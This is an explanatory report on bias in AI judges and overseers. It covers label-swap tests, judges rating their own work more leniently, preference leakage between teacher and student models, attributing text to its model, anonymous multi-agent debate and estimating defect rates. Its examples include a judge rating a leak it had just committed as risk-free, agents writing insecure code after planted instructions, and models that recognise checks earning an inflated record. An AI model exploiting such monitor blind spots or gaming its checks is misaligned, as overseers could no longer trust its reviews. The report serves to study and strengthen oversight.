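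DeepSeek's explanation was that someone from China should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 rated a statement supporting publicly funded healthcare 95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Its stated objection was that the statement didn't fit the American system. In both cases the judge seems to have assessed whether the statement suited its author rather than the statement itself.

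Agreeing with a political statement is different from judging quality, so these numbers are weak evidence of how a judge would treat code. But the experiment shows why a tester should look at the largest individual changes as well as the average. The judges gave most statements an agreement score of 90 or above when they saw no author, and an average drop of a few points could hide some complete reversals.

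*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, suggests running an evaluation once with the source and once without it. This is an easy way to notice that a name has changed a verdict. It doesn't show whether the change was justified or whether any name would have caused it, so it is useful as a first check but doesn't replace a full label-swap test.

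### Asking the judge for its reasons

A simpler test would be to read the judge's explanations and look for mentions of the source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. Six older LLM judges had to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative stories, and give a brief reason for each choice. The researchers told the judges that a human had written one text and an LLM the other, and then swapped the labels.

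On the stories, judges were 7 to 45 percentage points more likely to choose a text with the human label than with the LLM label, depending on the judge. No judge mentioned the label in more than 2% of its explanations, so someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong. The 7 to 45 point differences may understate the problem, because they compare overall selection rates, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out.

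Judges that do mention a label aren't necessarily less biased. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled the factual answers as coming from 1950 or 2025, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, but the 2025 label still raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 32 percentage points. The same model mentioned labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of explanations, even though they barely affected its choices. Mentioning a label is therefore poor evidence of whether it influenced the judge. However, the judges gave only a short reason, and a longer record of their reasoning might reveal more.

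### Comparing judges from different developers

A label-swap test measures only the effect of the name, so it can't detect a judge that favours its own outputs when no name is shown, perhaps because of their style. Measuring how often a judge prefers its own developer's models can't establish bias either, because those models may be better.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to score 24 models on honesty, safety and similar qualities, and two Claude models ranked highest. To check for in-group bias (favouring models from the judge's own developer), they had Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 transcripts.

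On a five-point scale, the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than the rest, GPT-5.2 scored them 0.39 points higher, and Gemini scored them 0.35 points higher. Real differences in quality should affect all three gaps, while a preference for Claude's own family should affect only the Claude judge's. In-group bias should therefore make the Claude judge's gap larger than the others'. Its gap is smaller than the outside judges' average of 0.37, so this comparison gives no evidence of in-group bias.

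The judges also use the scale differently. GPT-5.2 gave an average score of 3.43 and Claude gave 4.06, and some judges spread their scores more widely than others. After adjusting for these differences, Petrova and Burden found that a negligible in-group bias of 0.01 points remained.

This is good evidence that the Claude judge didn't give Claude models special treatment. It is weaker evidence that Claude models deserved their lead, because all three judges could share a bias, as in the blog-post experiment. With true labels, Gemini's posts got 0% of Claude's votes, about 1% of ChatGPT's and 11% of Gemini's own. A tester who compared only those three judges would have found that Gemini favoured its own posts by about 10 percentage points, but might also have concluded that the posts were bad, because even Gemini rarely chose them. The label swap showed that much of the penalty came from Gemini's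 name.

Petrova and Burden compared the Claude judge with people on 50 transcripts and found that their scores correlated strongly, at 0.84. However, the people and the judge rarely picked out the same faults, and the comparison doesn't show whether people would have given Claude models the same lead. Petrova and Burden also report the gap only for Claude models, so GPT-5.2 might favour OpenAI's models, or Gemini might favour Google's.

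A company could combine the two methods by having judges from several developers score the same outputs with and without names. If a judge scores its own developer's outputs higher than the outside judges do, but only when names are visible, the name is causing the bias. If it also does so without names, hiding them won't solve the problem. If all the judges score a model lower when they see its name, they share a low opinion of the model, which the company can compare with its actual error rate.

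### How a reputation becomes a bad prior

A model can learn to favour a source because that source was better in its training data. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with websites as the sources rather than AI models. The researchers invented pairs of online shops and trained three language models to choose between products. In one version of the training, the better product came from a particular shop 80% of the time. When the models were then offered equally good products from both shops, they chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. When the better product had come from each shop equally often in training, they chose each about half the time.

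Favouring the shop was a reasonable habit during training, but it persisted when the products were equal. An LLM judge could likewise learn a model's reputation from training data and keep applying it after the developer releases a better or worse checkpoint under the same name. If a model was released after the judge's training, the judge has learned no reputation for it and may treat its name like an invented one.

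Song and colleagues also tested 12 existing models as shopping, hotel-booking and literature-search agents. They first worked out which websites each agent preferred when the items met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from a website the agent tended to avoid, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the websites were reversed. These figures leave out cases in which the agent chose both items or neither. The name did harm here because it led the agents to choose items that met fewer of the user's requirements.

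When a judge chooses between outputs, swapping the source names on two equally good programs can show that it prefers one source. It is worth also swapping the names on a correct program and a buggy one, to test whether that preference is strong enough to make the judge choose the buggy program.

Telling the agents that the source was irrelevant barely helped. In one experiment, Song and colleagues left out the prices of two products and told five agents that a product's web address had no relation to its price. The instruction changed how often the agents chose the preferred shop by about 1 percentage point at most. Giving both products the same price worked better, reducing the rate by 3 to 28 points. The agents seem to have been using the shop's reputation to fill in missing information.

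### A name is not an accurate record

Most of these experiments gave the judge a name and left it to decide what the name implied. None gave it the source's actual error rate on similar work. The experiments are therefore evidence that reputations absorbed in training make poor priors, but they don't show that measured error rates would be poor priors too. In the example with A and B, the source-aware overseer did better because it had the correct rates, whereas a judge that sees only the names has to guess them.

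One of Song and colleagues' experiments comes a little closer to testing a record. They told the agents that the shop the agents usually avoided tended to be cheap. All five agents then chose their preferred shop less often, by between 7 and 23 percentage points. So the agents responded to a direct claim about a source, even though they ignored the instruction to disregard the shop as irrelevant to the price. But the claim was one general sentence with no measured rate behind it, so we can't tell whether they responded by the right amount.

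*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) addresses the more relevant question of whether LLMs rely on an imperfect partner as much as its reliability warrants. A company could study this with its own judge by keeping the output and the source's name fixed and changing only the stated percentage of the source's past outputs that were defective. If that figure rose from 2% to 20%, the odds the judge gives for a defect should rise by a factor of about 12.

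## Hiding the source and checking that it is hidden

If a label-swap test shows that a judge misuses model names, a company can remove them from the prompt. Names are the easiest clue to remove, but removing them may not be enough because a judge can also infer the source from the output's position in the conversation and from its style, which is the hardest clue to remove.

### Names and metadata

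A code change can reveal its author in many places besides the author field. An agent may sign the description, name the branch after itself or name itself in a comment at the top of a file, and the test log may show which folder it worked in. A filter that deletes known names will miss any name not on its list. It's safer to build the judge's prompt only from the fields the judge needs, such as the task, the code and the test results, and then search those for names.

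The software that runs the judge can also give it identifying information. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to work out who had written various texts. In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding tool, quoted the account holder's email address when identifying a text that person had written. The researchers sent most of their later queries directly to the models' programming interfaces to keep such details out.

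The operator still needs the true source for its records, so it can replace the name with a random identifier and keep the key. Each output should get a new identifier. If one model is always "Source 7" and a judge sees several of its outputs in one conversation, the earlier outputs can affect how the judge rates the later ones.

### Position in the conversation

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and others as its own. A coding tool may prompt a model to write a change and then, in the same conversation, to judge whether the change is correct. Even though no name appears, the change is in a turn marked as the model's own, which identifies the model as the source.

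*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes judges more lenient. Ten models rated code changes and other actions. The action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, in the judge's own previous turn, or in the same turn in which the judge rated it. The study compared ratings of the same action, so its quality could not explain any difference.

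One experiment used fixes for real software bugs, which the researchers could check by running each project's tests. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing fixes from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

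The judge put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order when the fix appeared in a new conversation (a score of 0.99), about 8% when it was in the judge's previous turn (0.92) and about 11% when the judge wrote and rated it in one turn (0.89). These figures are for one of the ten judges, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that judge was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

Failing fixes caused most of the damage because their ratings rose more than those of passing ones. In another test, models had written insecure code after reading malicious instructions that the researchers planted in a project's files. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve such code if it appeared in the judge's own turn. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when it had just committed the leak itself.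 Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the effect.

Telling a judge who had written the code made little difference to its scores. Khullar and colleagues showed judges the same insecure code in a new conversation and either said that the judge had written it, said that another model had, or didn't mention the source. A judge's average scores under these prompts typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

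That seems to conflict with the label-swap experiments, where explicit names sometimes changed verdicts a lot. Part of the conflict probably comes from measurement. Khullar and colleagues averaged scores for single outputs, and in the blog-post experiment, names changed such scores much less than they changed choices between outputs. The labels also differed, since "Claude" and "a person from China" have reputations, while "you wrote this" includes no name that could have one.

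Position may have a larger effect than a label because the model can discount a claim in the user's prompt, whereas the text in its own turn is part of what it has already done. Khullar and colleagues compare this to commitment bias in people, who may stick with a failing plan because they started it, but they haven't established the mechanism. The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when the action in the judge's turn had actually come from another model. The conversation format alone therefore doesn't explain the leniency, and the judge seems to recognise its own work in some way.

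The remedy is to copy the output into the user's turn of a new conversation. This takes more computation than a follow-up question because the model must reread the material. A company that keeps the follow-up format should at least test it on changes the judge has just written. In the bug-fix test, the judge scored 0.99 in every format when the fixes came from another model, so a test set of other models' code would not have revealed the problem.

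The experiments used short, simple tasks, and Khullar and colleagues don't know how large the effect would be in long agent sessions. An AUROC of 0.99 is nearly perfect, so these fixes were probably easier to sort than the changes reviewers usually see.

### Self-preference without a name

Moving an output to a new conversation doesn't change its wording, and the wording alone may lead a judge to favour its own work. One proposed reason is familiarity. A language model tends to assign a high probability to its own outputs, and earlier research cited by Khullar and colleagues traces self-preference to judges giving higher scores to text they find probable. Another proposed reason is that the judge recognises its own writing and prefers it for that reason.

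In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to reduce self-preference by making the judge's own writing harder for it to recognise. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, some of which included its own. A judge's own answer may be the better one, so the researchers kept only pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. They also discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

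The stronger judges overrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 gave its own answers a 73% win rate against other models, but the correct figure was 66%. When their own answer was the wrong one, judges were more likely to choose it if they also identified it as their own in a separate test (a correlation of 0.63).

Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and more likely to choose the correct rival answer. People who compared 500 examples rated the two versions as equal in quality, and the same edits affected judges less when made to another model's answer. Both results suggest that the edits did not work simply by making the answer worse. In a smaller experiment on code, changing a program's style without changing its results on the available tests had a similar benefit.

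A fuller rewrite had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and preferred their own wrong answers more. Without a difference in style to judge by, they seem to have picked the answer they agreed with. A judge that has misread a passage will tend to agree with an answer based on the same misreading, whoever wrote it.

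To compare the two influences, Mahbub and Feng paired the judge's chosen option with the rival's explanation, and the rival's option with one written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written, so style sometimes outweighed their original belief. The two weaker judges didn't show this pattern.

Blinding can reduce self-preference that comes from recognising a style, but it can't remove self-preference that comes from mistakes the judge shares with the model it is judging, because the judge would make those mistakes about an anonymous answer too. Catching them calls for different evidence, such as hidden tests or a judge that makes different errors. The paraphrasing experiment leaves open whether a rewrite by an unrelated model would work better than one by the judge.

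### Preference leakage between related models

A judge may also favour models that learned from it. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on a larger model's answers and then use the larger model as a judge. The student picks up the larger model's habits of style and format, and the larger model then favours answers that show them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this bias its name.

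Li and colleagues trained each student model on 30,000 answers from one teacher model, either GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. They then compared the students' answers in pairs, with both students' teachers as judges. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge and 40% when Gemini is, its average win rate is 50%, and the 60% from its own teacher is 20% above that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

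With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias therefore isn't universal. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that supplied the training answers:

| Relation between the judge and the model that supplied the training answers | Preference leakage score |
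|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One model trained on the other's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but another series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

A judge that differs from the source can therefore still be biased towards it. The score also rose with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, with no clear safe level. This is a problem for operators because developers often don't disclose what they trained a model on.

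The judges didn't need to recognise their students to favour them. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But Li and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model, to tell the three students apart, and it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers therefore contained traces of their teachers, which might have influenced the judges even though they couldn't use them to identify the source.

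The leakage score shows that when the judges disagree, they favour their own students, but it doesn't show which judge is right. Li and colleagues therefore also used pairs of answers that humans had judged, in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. The rate of errors in that model's favour was 17.8 percentage points higher than the rate of errors against it, so the bias did cause mistakes.

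Paraphrasing the answers didn't help in that test and left the difference at 18.7 points. In a separate experiment, a rewrite meant to remove style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and one aimed at format cut it to 9.8%. The two experiments used different measures and data, so it's hard to say why only the targeted rewrites worked. The best remedy in the test with human verdicts was to estimate the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and correct its scores, which reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

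### Identifying a model from its text

Removing every trace of a model's style from ordinary prose seems infeasible. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models of different families. They trained a simple classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. On prompts it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

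The researchers then removed the opening and closing words, the formatting, the capital letters and the punctuation, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 67%. Having another model paraphrase the whole answer before making the same cuts lowered it to 56%. Length and layout lost most of their value as clues, but the models' word choices still helped identify the source.

The classifier's accuracy depended on the task. For one set of prompts, it identified the source of 95% of arguments and pieces of advice but only 36% of rewritten texts and 39% of summaries of supplied sources. Models are harder to identify when the task determines most of what they write. An operator might therefore hide the source better by making every model fill in the same detailed form than by paraphrasing free-form answers.

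Shorter outputs also reveal less about which model wrote them. After full paraphrasing and the other cuts, the classifier was right 22% to 27% of the time when given 50 words and about 50% of the time when given the whole answer. But shortening the output also leaves the judge less to inspect.

Code seems to be at least as easy to trace to its model as prose. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier identified, with 95.4% accuracy, which of five models had written a piece of code. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes another classifier that told five chat systems apart with 97.1% accuracy, which fell to 88.9% after researchers shuffled the words. Formatting marks such as headings and lists were enough on their own to give 73.1% accuracy.

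An LLM judge may not need training to recognize where a text came from. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers and asked five frontier models to name the author, without giving them a list to choose from. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 59% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 29%.

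These guesses were much less reliable for other developers and for exact models. Even Fable named the right developer for only 35% of texts from the remaining eight developers, and it identified the exact model for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer. Fable, Opus and Argon also attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this may be because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 learned from Claude's outputs.

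So if an operator removes only the name, a strong judge may still identify the developer but not the checkpoint. That could be worse than giving it the true name, because the judge might assess a new model by an older one's reputation, or Kimi by Claude's. But Desai and colleagues asked the models directly who had written each text, and a judge that can answer this question may not consider authorship when reviewing code.

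### A leak test

An operator can check how well it has hidden the source by trying to identify the source from the outputs. It should collect outputs from each source on the same tasks and prepare them exactly as it would for the judge. It can ask the judge, in a separate conversation, to pick the source of each output from a list. It should also train a classifier to identify the source, using some of the tasks for training and the others for testing, because the classifier may do well by memorizing tasks if the same ones appear in both sets.

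Both results need to be compared with the right chance level. Chance is 50% when two sources produced equal numbers of outputs, but if one source produced 80% of them, a guesser that always names that source is right 80% of the time. Equal numbers therefore make the results easier to interpret. The test also needs enough outputs. With 100 from each of two sources, a guesser with no information will usually score between about 43% and 57%, so a score of 55% is weak evidence of a leak.

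Accuracy can miss some leaks. A judge that attributes every Kimi output to Claude and every Qwen output to GPT is never right, but it has separated the two sources perfectly and may treat them differently. The operator should therefore check which names the judge gives to each source's outputs, as well as how often it is correct. A score far below chance is a warning for the same reason. In one test by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.3 had to pick its student's answer from a pair and was right only 29.8% of the time. Unless something else about the test explains that result, Llama 3.3 could tell the answers apart but was misreading the clue.

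A judge that can't name the source may still favour it, as the experiments with student models show, so the classifier is a stricter test than asking the judge. If a good classifier does no better than chance, the judge probably has few clues to the source. If the classifier can identify the source but the judge can't, the operator should still check for bias by comparing the judge's scores with those of unrelated judges or with known outcomes.

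A perfect result on the leak test isn't always desirable. If one model writes more bugs than another, a classifier can use the bugs to tell them apart, but the judge needs to see those bugs. Heavy rewriting is risky because the rewriting model might fix a defect or introduce one. For code, it seems safer to standardise the layout automatically and leave the logic alone, even if some of the author's style remains. If a judge needs a paraphrase to compare style or clarity fairly, the original should be checked separately.

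### Anonymous answers in debates among AI agents

Some AI debates have no separate judge. Several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and take a majority vote. Each agent is both a source and an overseer, and the usual prompt labels each answer as the agent's own or a peer's.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied how these labels affect an agent when it disagrees with a peer. *Conformity* is the probability that the agent switches to the peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the probability that it keeps its own. The gap between the two shows which way the agent leans, but not why. An agent might switch because it already doubted its answer or because it gives extra credit to anything a peer says.

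Their model separates these reasons by treating an agent's beliefs as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities.) When the agent reads the two answers, it adds an amount w_self to the weight of its own answer and w_peer to the weight of its peer's. If a_self and a_peer are the weights before reading, then:

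conformity − obstinacy = [(a_peer − a_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] ÷ new total weight

The first difference, the *belief difference*, reflects what the agent already thought of the two answers. The second, the *identity bias*, reflects how much more credit the agent gives to a peer than to itself.

Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer, 3 on its peer's and 1 on the rest. If it adds 5 to each of the two answers, the total becomes 20, so it keeps its own answer 55% of the time (11/20) and switches to its peer's 40% of the time (8/20). If it instead adds 1 to its own answer and 9 to its peer's, it keeps its answer 35% of the time and switches 60% of the time. Its beliefs before reading are the same in both cases, but the switching rate minus the keeping rate rises from −15 to +25 percentage points.

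To remedy this, Choi and colleagues remove the labels and show the agent "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" in random order, so it has no stated reason to give either more weight. The *Identity Bias Coefficient* is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, which is 40 points, or 0.40, in the example. The coefficient is positive when the labels make the agent defer to its peer and negative when they make it favour itself.

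The experiments covered five models and four sets of questions, using debates among copies of one model. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the labels mostly made agents too deferential. The largest change was for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With labels, the model switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%, a gap of 2.4 points.

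Anonymity worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B. On the same medical questions, its gap went from 0.151 to −0.157, reversing direction without shrinking. The two answers come from identical copies and appear in random order, so an agent should be unable to tell which is its own, and the true gap should be zero. The remaining gap may be due to chance or to another clue left in the prompt.

The bias also runs in the opposite direction from the one Khullar and colleagues found, and explicit labels had a large effect here. The tasks may explain both differences. In a debate, the agent has to reconsider its answer in light of other opinions, which encourages it to change that answer, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating of a single action. The labelled debate prompt also always put the agent's own answer first, so the coefficient may include the effect of order as well as identity.

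### Whether anonymity made the answers more accurate

Accuracy stayed largely the same in the three models for which Choi and colleagues report it, even though the agents' behaviour changed a lot. Agents can defer to each other far too much without making the group less accurate. If one agent is right, the other is wrong and each adopts the other's answer, there is still one right answer and one wrong one.

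Choi and colleagues also prove that, in their model, anonymity shouldn't be expected to raise accuracy. If all the agents start with the same beliefs, reading one another's answers doesn't change the average probability of a correct answer. Removing labels doesn't change that result, because it adds no evidence. However, the proof treats each answer as a vote and leaves out the possibility that an agent notices which argument is better.

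This sometimes seems to happen. With Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymity led to a 64.3% drop in how often a wrong peer talked a right agent out of its answer, but only a 14.9% drop in how often a right peer corrected a wrong agent. The agents handled disagreement better, but this may have affected too few questions to change the majority vote much. So far, the evidence suggests that anonymous debate makes agents less suggestible, but there is little evidence that it gives better final answers.

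### When the agents differ in skill

Giving every answer equal weight makes sense for copies of one model, because no copy is more likely to be right than another. When some agents are more accurate than others, equal weighting discards information. Suppose agent A is right 90% of the time and agent B 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B. If they disagree, the odds that A is right are 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

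An overseer that always follows A is right 90% of the time. An overseer that can't tell the agents apart and learns nothing from their arguments has to choose at random when they disagree, so it is right 75% of the time. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily fix this. If three agents like B all disagree with A, the odds still favour A by about 2.7 to 1, but an anonymous majority vote goes to the other three.

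Choi and colleagues tested groups of agents with different roles, such as a doctor and a general assistant, but the agents were all the same model given different instructions. The doctor and the assistant were each right about 80% of the time alone. Anonymity reduced the other agents' conformity to both by a third. Because the two were about equally accurate, hiding their roles removed no useful information, so the experiment doesn't show what would be lost by anonymizing agents of unequal skill. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that identity can be a useful prior when it reflects real expertise.

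When the agents could see the titles, they switched to the assistant's answer in 64% of disagreements and to the doctor's in 52%, although the questions were medical. In a group of different models, an operator could keep the answers anonymous during the debate and weight the final votes by each agent's past performance. The agents might still recognise one another's styles, so the operator would need to run the leak test on the debate transcripts too.

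## Building a track record that deserves weight

An operator needs a reliable track record to weight agents' votes by past performance or to apply a base rate to a judge's verdict. To build one, it has to decide what counts as one source and which tasks to group together, find out which outputs were really defective, and turn the counts into a rate. It also has to notice when the source has changed too much for the old counts to apply.

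### Choosing the source and the task

One record per checkpoint is not enough, because a checkpoint's behaviour also depends on how the operator runs it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, even a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that built its record with reasoning on, then turned reasoning off to save money, would be relying on the wrong record even though the checkpoint was the same.

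A model's behaviour can also depend on how it is accessed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT-4o responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The model showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the programming interface (API) as in the ChatGPT app. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) likewise reports that "the same model" can behave differently when different companies serve it.

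It would be reasonable to keep a separate track record for each combination of checkpoint, provider, instructions, tools and reasoning setting. But most combinations will have too few outputs for that, so it's better to log these details with every output and decide later which outputs to pool.

Each kind of task also needs its own track record. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered 77% of a set of biology questions correctly but only 33% of the law questions. An average over both would be far too low for biology and far too high for law. A coding agent probably needs separate records for login code and documentation.

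### Finding out which outputs were defective

Hidden tests, rollbacks and audits by engineers who haven't seen the judge's verdict can all supply the independent outcomes that a track record needs.

The defect rate the company measures also depends on which outputs it checks. In the earlier example, 2% of source A's outputs were defective. If the company audited only the outputs its judge flagged, it would find defects in 14% of them. If it discarded the flagged outputs and learned only about the ones it released, it would find defects in 0.5%. To estimate the true rate, it should audit a random sample of all A's outputs, or audit a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the rest and correct for that when it adds up the counts.

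Some defects take months to appear, so last week's changes will seem to have fewer defects than last year's unless the company tracks both for the same length of time. A source that can recognise the checks may also earn a better record than it deserves.

### Estimating the rate

Suppose 3 of the 50 outputs from a company's new checkpoint were defective. That's 6%, but 50 outputs is a small sample, and the company also knows that the previous checkpoint failed 2 times in 100. It can use both records through *beta-binomial estimation*.

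The company first decides how much the predecessor's record is worth. Say it counts the 100 old outputs as only 20 and keeps the 2% failure rate, which gives 0.4 failures and 19.6 successes. It then adds the new checkpoint's 3 failures and 47 successes:

estimated failure rate = (0.4 + 3) ÷ (20 + 50) = 3.4 ÷ 70 ≈ 4.9%

The estimate is between 2% and 6%, and closer to 6% because the new checkpoint's own outputs make up 50 of the 70. A beta distribution with parameters 3.4 and 66.6 describes the company's uncertainty about the rate. This is the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet distribution that Choi and colleagues used for debating agents. It gives a 95% probability that the true rate is between about 1% and 11%. In the earlier example, flags were worth acting on only if a source's defect rate was above about 5%, so this record doesn't yet show whether the new checkpoint's rate is above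 that limit.

The discount reflects how much the company expects checkpoints to differ. Counting the old record as 20 outputs means the company expects the new failure rate to differ from the old one by roughly 3 percentage points. The estimate would be 3.3% if the company gave the old record full weight and 6% if it ignored that record. A company that has been through several upgrades can base the discount on how much failure rates changed each time. The discount matters less as outputs from the new checkpoint accumulate. After 30 failures in 500 outputs, the estimate is 5.8% with the discounted record and 6% without it.

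Borrowing from a predecessor in this way has a precedent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists the past failures of similar software among the evidence that Bayesian assessments of safety-critical systems can use.

If there is no predecessor, the company can start from one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, as in the method that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend in *Position* for small tests of language models. Three failures in 50 then give an estimate of 7.7%, with a range of about 2% to 16%. Bowyer and colleagues warn against the textbook margin of error, which relies on large samples. For 3 failures in 50, it gives a range of −0.6% to 12.6%, although a failure rate can't be negative. For a source with no failures, it gives a range of zero width, which would mean the company was certain that the source never fails.

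A source that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing 100 outputs without a failure, so a clean record of 100 outputs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean outputs, so a short clean record is very weak evidence against rare sabotage. The company also shouldn't enter the rate as zero, because if the starting odds of a defect are zero, they stay at zero however strongly the judge's verdict indicates a defect.

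All these ranges are too narrow if failures come in clusters. Fifty changes to one project may share a single misunderstanding, and they would then provide much less evidence than 50 independent outputs. In Kaplan's tests of self-interest, for example, the model answers 30 questions, each worded six ways, and Kaplan treats the results as 30 independent observations rather than 180.

### How much models change under one name

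A track record is useful only while the model behaves as it did when the company collected the outcomes. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those versions had separate dates, so a careful operator could have kept a separate record for each, which is harder to do when a model changes under the same name.

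Kirgis and colleagues compared their results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 with another project's results for the same name in August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, this had reversed. The comparison covers only 14 conversations, which an AI model graded, and a difference in set-up could explain some of the change. However, ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, so the set-up is less likely to explain all of it. As the word "latest" implies, the provider may also put a new version behind the name.

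Evidence is mixed on whether model versions that are supposed to stay fixed behave the same over time. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) retested a dated version of GPT-5.4 on 164 programming problems after a few months. The model solved 93% the first time and 92% the second, a difference well within chance. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a change in a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it doesn't update. One part of the bias under study halved while another stayed the same, a selective change that a single overall score could have hidden. At a low effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June but in none later.

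*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked models to decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths of its original size. The other models' successors also favoured those founders, by different amounts. The paper also found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, and that they failed to give the promised notice in both cases that could be checked.

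*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation where AI agents could give to one another. The baseline rate of giving rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, though the model name stayed the same, while the main experimental conditions still raised or lowered giving as before. In both studies, the direction of an effect was more stable than its size. This makes track records less useful, because a decision rule depends on how high the defect rate is.

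To find out how often such changes happen, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) hourly for over four months. They detected 37 likely changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. The rate varied from 2.2 a year at one provider to none at OpenAI. Almost all the changes affected open-weight models, even though anyone can download a fixed copy of them.

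These studies show that a stable name doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, but they provide little evidence about defect rates. Most measured bias, generosity or conversational style, and the one that measured coding success found almost no change. Chauvin and colleagues could detect that something had changed, but not whether the model had become less reliable. At least one of the 37 changes they detected was probably superficial.

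### When the record expires

Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes. An operator can likewise start a new track record at that point, and give the old counts less weight, as it would a predecessor's, instead of deleting them. A fixed expiry date would be simpler, but it could discard a record that is still valid or keep an outdated one for months.

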